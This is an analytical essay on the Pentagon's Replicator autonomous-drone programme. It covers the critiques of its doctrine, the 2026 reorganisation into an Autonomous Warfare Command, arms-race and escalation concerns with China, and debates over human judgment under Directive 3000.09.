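In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, reported by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, the retired general David Petraeus and his co-author Isaac Flanagan argue that Replicator's leaders neglected an even more basic problem, how autonomous formations would fight. They say the programme concentrated on buying hardware and delivered only hundreds of systems. They also say the American forces have no joint doctrine, or shared guidance, for organising and commanding such formations, and that no major command is responsible for writing it. If this continues, they warn, the country will get "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare", according to Hvylya.

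The critics are wrong if they mean that Replicator's leaders ignored the question. Kumar said the regional commanders were responsible for working out how to use the systems, and Replicator paid for software to coordinate them. But a commander's plan for one region does not settle how many drone operators the Army should train or how the Navy should organise a squadron of uncrewed boats. Haley and colleagues support this part of the criticism. They found that changes to doctrine, training and organisation were the biggest bureaucratic obstacle to using new technology quickly, however fast the Pentagon bought it. They do not seem hostile to DIU, since they thank Kumar for her help and one of them had been special assistant to its deputy director.

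David Berger, the retired Marine commandant, would answer that troops have to try equipment before anyone can write good doctrine for it. At Brookings he favoured giving them a "60% solution" quickly and letting them find out what works. The brigade commander's experience supports him. Such trials work well for learning how one unit should use a few drones, but less well for a force of thousands, because no single unit can try out a campaign involving several services.

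Petraeus and Flanagan repeated their warning in May 2026, when the Pentagon was asking for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in the next budget. According to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), they argued that drones also need trained operators, educated leaders and maintenance. Oliverio puts the request at $53.6 billion, of which $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems and $4.3 billion would go to institutional systems and personnel. Writing doctrine costs much less than buying drones, so the $4.3 billion figure does not prove neglect. But more money for hardware will not help the people writing doctrine finish sooner.

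### What outlasted the deadline

Replicator moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a division of Special Operations Command. The Pentagon reorganised again in the summer of 2026, when Hegseth placed nearly all drone and counter-drone programmes under one new office that reports to the deputy secretary, according to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026). The services kept some of the largest projects, such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft.

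Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager* reports that DAWG and its work on swarms are now part of that manager's office. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that DIU became the main contact for industry. The office's founding memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, came ten months after Replicator's deadline and acknowledges that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale".

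Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy and use drones, and promised career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. This partly answers Petraeus and Flanagan, who had complained that no major command was responsible. But the command does not fully exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon needs legislation and hopes to establish it by 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt, led by DIU director Owen West and a Navy SEAL, is preparing for the command.

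Congress may be receptive, since the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command in its defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The start-up money is less certain because it depends on a separate spending bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). In early December, Project Agincourt's leaders were still setting near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

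Hicks and Sherman argue that Replicator's approach has lasted beyond its deadline. They estimate that a law passed in July 2025 provided $4 billion to $8 billion, or four to eight times Replicator's original budget, to expand the capabilities it had started to buy. The new administration continued the project even though it had rejected many of its predecessor's others.

Kumar's way of organising the work has not lasted as well. She relied on the services to lead, but Hegseth has now given a central office authority over most of their drone programmes. This may settle who owns the shared software, which her arrangement left open, but it is a different approach to making the Pentagon faster.

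She also said at Brookings that "human leadership" limited how many Replicators the Pentagon could run, because someone very senior had to keep pushing. Allen agreed that a deputy secretary could not personally direct 50 such programmes.

Replicator 2 was the first chance to see whether the process would work faster when repeated. In December 2024, Kumar said it was on track to deliver counter-drone defences within 18 to 24 months, according to the Defense Department. Haley and colleagues write that this period was not supposed to start until Congress provided money for the 2026 budget year. The task force that took over Replicator 2 announced its first purchase in January 2026, 16 months after the Pentagon had launched the effort, whereas Replicator 1 had delivered its first drones in about nine months.

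## Does answering China with mass autonomy feed an arms race?

In an arms race, each side builds more weapons in response to the other's. Critics who fear one have criticised Replicator and Hicks's case for it, not Kumar, and she did not mention arms races in her long discussion at Brookings. Their warnings are still relevant to her work because she helped run the programme and later wanted the Pentagon to spend far more on autonomous systems.

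Some critics expect American drones to make China build more. Others think such weapons would make a crisis harder to control, or that hurrying to keep up with a rival leaves too little time for testing and human judgment.

### Would China build more in response?

Hicks had promised to counter China's numbers with large numbers of American drones. William Hartung, in *Will the Pentagon’s Techno-Fantasies Pave the Way for War with China?*, called this the launch of "techno-war" and wrote that the swarms could hit thousands of targets in China at short notice. Hicks presented the drones as a way to stop aggression, but Chinese planners may see them as Hartung does, because a drone that can reach an invasion fleet in the strait may also be able to reach the port it sailed from.

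Some supporters of Replicator share the worry. Eric Rosenbach, who had written with Kumar about China's digital currency, wrote the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* (2025) with Ethan Lee and Bethany Russell. They consider autonomous weapons necessary for Taiwan's defence but expect Replicator to worsen a "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm another, which then arms too. China could respond with its own drones, defences against American ones or more conventional weapons. They think such a race could favour Beijing because of its factories, lower costs and disregard for international law.

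A race to build more drones could also become a race to make them more autonomous. If China improves its jamming, drones that depend on an operator's signal stop working, and the United States has more reason to build drones that find and attack targets without one. The Belfer researchers expect better counter-drone defences to make the need for fully autonomous weapons more urgent.

Even if each side reacts to the other, the build-up may level off. Suppose the United States adds 100 drones, and each side then adds 0.8 drones for every one the other adds. China adds 80, the United States adds 64, and the additions keep shrinking toward a combined total of 500. If each side added 1.1 drones instead, every round would be larger than the last until money or factory capacity ran out. These ratios are invented, but anyone who predicts a runaway race needs evidence that each side would more than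 match the other's additions.

China was arming long before Replicator. According to the Belfer Center researchers, it has invested the equivalent of hundreds of billions of dollars in its forces since the mid-1990s and has built the world's largest navy by number of ships. It stepped up its military activity around Taiwan in August 2022, a year before Hicks's speech. Replicator could still have sped up this build-up or changed what China bought.

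New Chinese hardware does not settle whether mass autonomy feeds an arms race. The manufacturer AVIC displayed its Haiyan-I drone in Sichuan in November 2023, less than three months after the speech, too soon to have designed it in response. The Hurricane-3000, a microwave weapon, appeared at an airshow in Guangdong a year later. It fits the critics' prediction better because microwave weapons can destroy small drones, but the war in Ukraine had already given every army a reason to want such defences.

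Purchasing records are more promising. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examines thousands of public requests for proposals that the Chinese armed forces issued between January 2023 and December 2024. These cover almost eight months before Hicks's speech and sixteen months after it, so researchers can look for a change in what China wanted. But even a sharp rise in drone requests after August 2023 would not prove that Replicator caused it. The buyers could have been learning from Ukraine, following older plans or taking advantage of better AI. The records also exclude secret purchases.

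Chinese television coverage and commentary are even weaker evidence. Coverage would show that people in Beijing had noticed Replicator, but broadcasters might play up an American threat to justify weapons the army had already ordered. Mockery would not prove indifference either, since commentators can call a programme a fantasy while the armed forces prepare for it. A Chinese planning document recording a change of course because of Replicator would be much better evidence. For now, the public record contains clearer evidence of the United States reacting to China than of China reacting to Replicator.

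An analyst Luisa Rodriguez interviewed objects to calling military AI an "arms race", because AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He sees a competition over which armed forces can learn to use the technology. His figure is evidence against an all-out spending contest, but a small share can grow quickly, as Hegseth's request for $50 billion suggests.

Some campaigners worry about secrecy as much as the number of weapons. A group of organisations warned in a letter, reported by Common Dreams, that the "mere ambiguity" of the American position on autonomous weapons could spur a catastrophic arms race. If Beijing cannot tell whether American drones choose their own targets, it has to prepare for the possibility that they do. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, urged Hicks and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to make clear that Replicator's AI weapons would not be "empowered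 to kill on the battlefield".

A public promise might reassure American voters more than Chinese planners, who could not inspect the software and would know that an update could change it. Hicks also wanted to keep her plans from Beijing. A supporter of Replicator can accept that China will respond and still want the drones if they make an invasion less likely.

### Could expendable drones make a crisis harder to control?

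Two months after Replicator's launch, The Nation (2023) published a warning that thousands of drones could overwhelm human commanders and increase the risk of nuclear war. The Belfer Center researchers also take the danger of escalation seriously and describe how it might arise in a blockade of Taiwan, which they consider China's most likely strategy.

The researchers describe a scenario in which Chinese coastguard crews board cargo ships while the navy waits nearby, and each government tries to make the other back down without starting a war. A weapon that fired too readily could start one, but a weapon that always held back would be of little use. The researchers doubt that the right balance would be easy to program. They expect the president and senior commanders to keep decisions about firing for themselves and to use machines for tasks such as gathering intelligence.

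Threatening to use autonomous weapons might not help either. The United States could announce that its drones would attack any Chinese ship that crossed a certain line, but Beijing could not check whether commanders had given them that instruction. If Chinese leaders suspected a bluff, they might send ships a little further each time to find out.

When she announced Replicator, Hicks said that autonomous systems "put fewer people at risk". That is a strong argument for using them in a war, and the lower risk may also help in a crisis, because a president faces less pressure to retaliate for a lost drone than for a lost crew. But a president may also be more willing to send a drone than a crew.

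The Belfer researchers give an example, though they present it as a use for Replicator's drones rather than a warning. Taiwan controls the island of Kinmen, which is less than four kilometres from the Chinese mainland at its nearest point. If Chinese troops attacked it, the United States and Taiwan could send Altius-600 drones, and Taiwanese commanders could order them to strike. The strikes would be meant to inflict losses on China without an open battle between American and Chinese forces. But they would still kill Chinese soldiers with American weapons, and Beijing might see little difference between that and open battle.

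The researchers write that in the far future, autonomous weapons might give a decisive advantage to whichever side used them aggressively at the start of a war. The weaker side might then threaten to use more destructive weapons. The Nation's nuclear warning could come true in this way, but the researchers think current autonomous weapons are too limited to change the balance between the United States and China in the near term.

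O'Hanlon raised another nuclear danger at Brookings. An enemy might hide robotic weapons near American submarine ports and attack the submarines as they came and went. Allen replied that drones in a surprise attack would probably always get through, and that the hard part was smuggling them close enough. Ukraine had managed to do that in Operation Spiderweb earlier that year. Any country with cheap drones and good spies could try the same, so cancelling Replicator would not have removed the danger.

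### Does the hurry squeeze out human judgment?

If the Pentagon has to move as fast as the threat, as Kumar wanted, China's progress sets the schedule, whether or not a weapon is ready. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) raised a similar concern three months after Replicator's launch.

The Pentagon's main safeguard is Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Hicks approved the current version in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator (Department of Defense, *DoD Directive 3000.09*, 2023). According to the department's summary, designers must let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

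The policy does not require a person to approve every shot. In 2021 an Army colonel working on counter-drone policy said that the rules required a human to authorise each engagement at some point, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level of human judgment. A commander might satisfy the policy by choosing the area, time and type of target, then launching a weapon that finds the target itself.

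The Department of Defense directive also leaves out unarmed platforms and mines, although the Belfer researchers think American commanders might use advanced smart mines around a blockaded Taiwan. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and found that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

Autonomous weapons face extra scrutiny. According to the Belfer Center researchers, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve such a weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. Admiral Grady, the vice chairman at the time, also led Replicator's steering group with Hicks. His double role probably made quick reviews easier, but it also made them less independent of the programme.

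Replicator may have needed few of these reviews at first. The Belfer researchers think the Switchblade probably counts as semi-autonomous, because operators program its targets in advance and can call off an attack while the radio link works. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two-year deadline shortened any review.

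Human supervision may not be enough if the supervisor has no time to think. In *Hands on the Trigger*, published in April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that supervision of fast-moving weapons can become rubber-stamping, because people tend to trust the machine's recommendation and it works faster than they can check it. The group accepts that autonomy is most valuable when an enemy has cut communications, but notes that nobody can then call the weapon back. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders.

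Using many drones at once makes it harder for a person to review each target. If 100 drones each found a target at the same time and one operator spent five seconds on each, the last drone would wait more than eight minutes for a decision. The Pentagon could add operators, let one person approve whole groups of targets, or let the machines decide. Adding operators gives up some of the personnel savings that made swarms attractive, and the other two options reduce the judgment a person applies to each target.

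In June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the rules in Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the order also requires a yearly review of the directive and keeps commanders personally accountable. But in a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that the short deadline raised doubts about whether officials had studied the risks to American troops.

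Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, argued that if a hastily fielded weapon killed an ally's civilians, that ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy that understood this could try to trick the weapon into causing such an accident. This should concern even people who care only about military strength, because the United States would need bases in allied countries to defend Taiwan, and losing them could do far more harm than a few more months of testing.

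Noah Tan wrote in Just Security in late July that the update was still pending. He thought the directive needed clearer definitions rather than a wholesale overhaul, since people use "autonomous weapon" for very different machines. Kumar worked under the 2023 rules, which may change for her successors.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would write the main requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also make the Pentagon tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons, but that it does not spell out what human judgment would look like. If the bill passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase on its own, though it would still decide much of what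 the phrase meant.

Vincent reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the new Autonomous Warfare Command, issued a memo on 30 November with tasks due by 4 December. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation they want. These deadlines show that the Pentagon still wants to move quickly, but they are administrative and do not prove that anyone is cutting tests short.

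### What Kumar thought would take longest

Kumar came closest to answering the critics near the end of the Brookings panel. O'Hanlon listed five capabilities he could imagine within a decade, including a mesh of drones over Seoul that would shoot down North Korean artillery fire, and asked which were achievable. Kumar thought all five were technically feasible but expected the constraints to be organisational and human. People would have to test the systems, "work through the autonomy policy directive" and decide where human judgment belonged. She called this "probably the longest pole in the tent", meaning the part that would take longest and hold up the rest.

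Kumar was talking about hypothetical systems, so she wasn't admitting that Replicator had skipped any steps. But she did support the critics on an important point. Two years after Hicks promised thousands of autonomous systems, Kumar, who had helped run the effort, thought the human role in future systems would be harder to settle than the engineering.

Kumar wanted the Pentagon to test and field systems "in a very rapid way so that we can get comfort" with them. Earlier in the discussion, she had said approvingly that the department's tests were "blowing up some boats". Frequent testing is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the Pentagon is moving too fast, since it reveals faults before the systems are used in a war. But if a test shows that a swarm is unreliable just before it is due, someone has to decide whether to meet the deadline or act on the result, and Kumar did not say which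 should come first.

Allen was less worried. He said that Pentagon policy would still require human judgment and that he was not "particularly worried about Terminators". He expected that within about two years cheap chips would let small drones pick out the weak point on a tank, while a person would still decide to send the drone. He also said that almost all current AI performs very poorly in unpredictable situations, which are common in war, and concluded that human judgment would matter more. Leaving the decision to a person is easiest when that person has seen the tank before the launch, but a drone that loses contact over the Taiwan Strait may have to identify which ships are warships without human help.

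Kumar did not discuss how China might respond if the United States built the much larger numbers of autonomous systems she wanted. O'Hanlon had also asked how soon the United States would need to think about swarms that attack on their own, and whether it should want them. He let the panellists choose among several questions, and Kumar talked about coordination, cost and supply chains.
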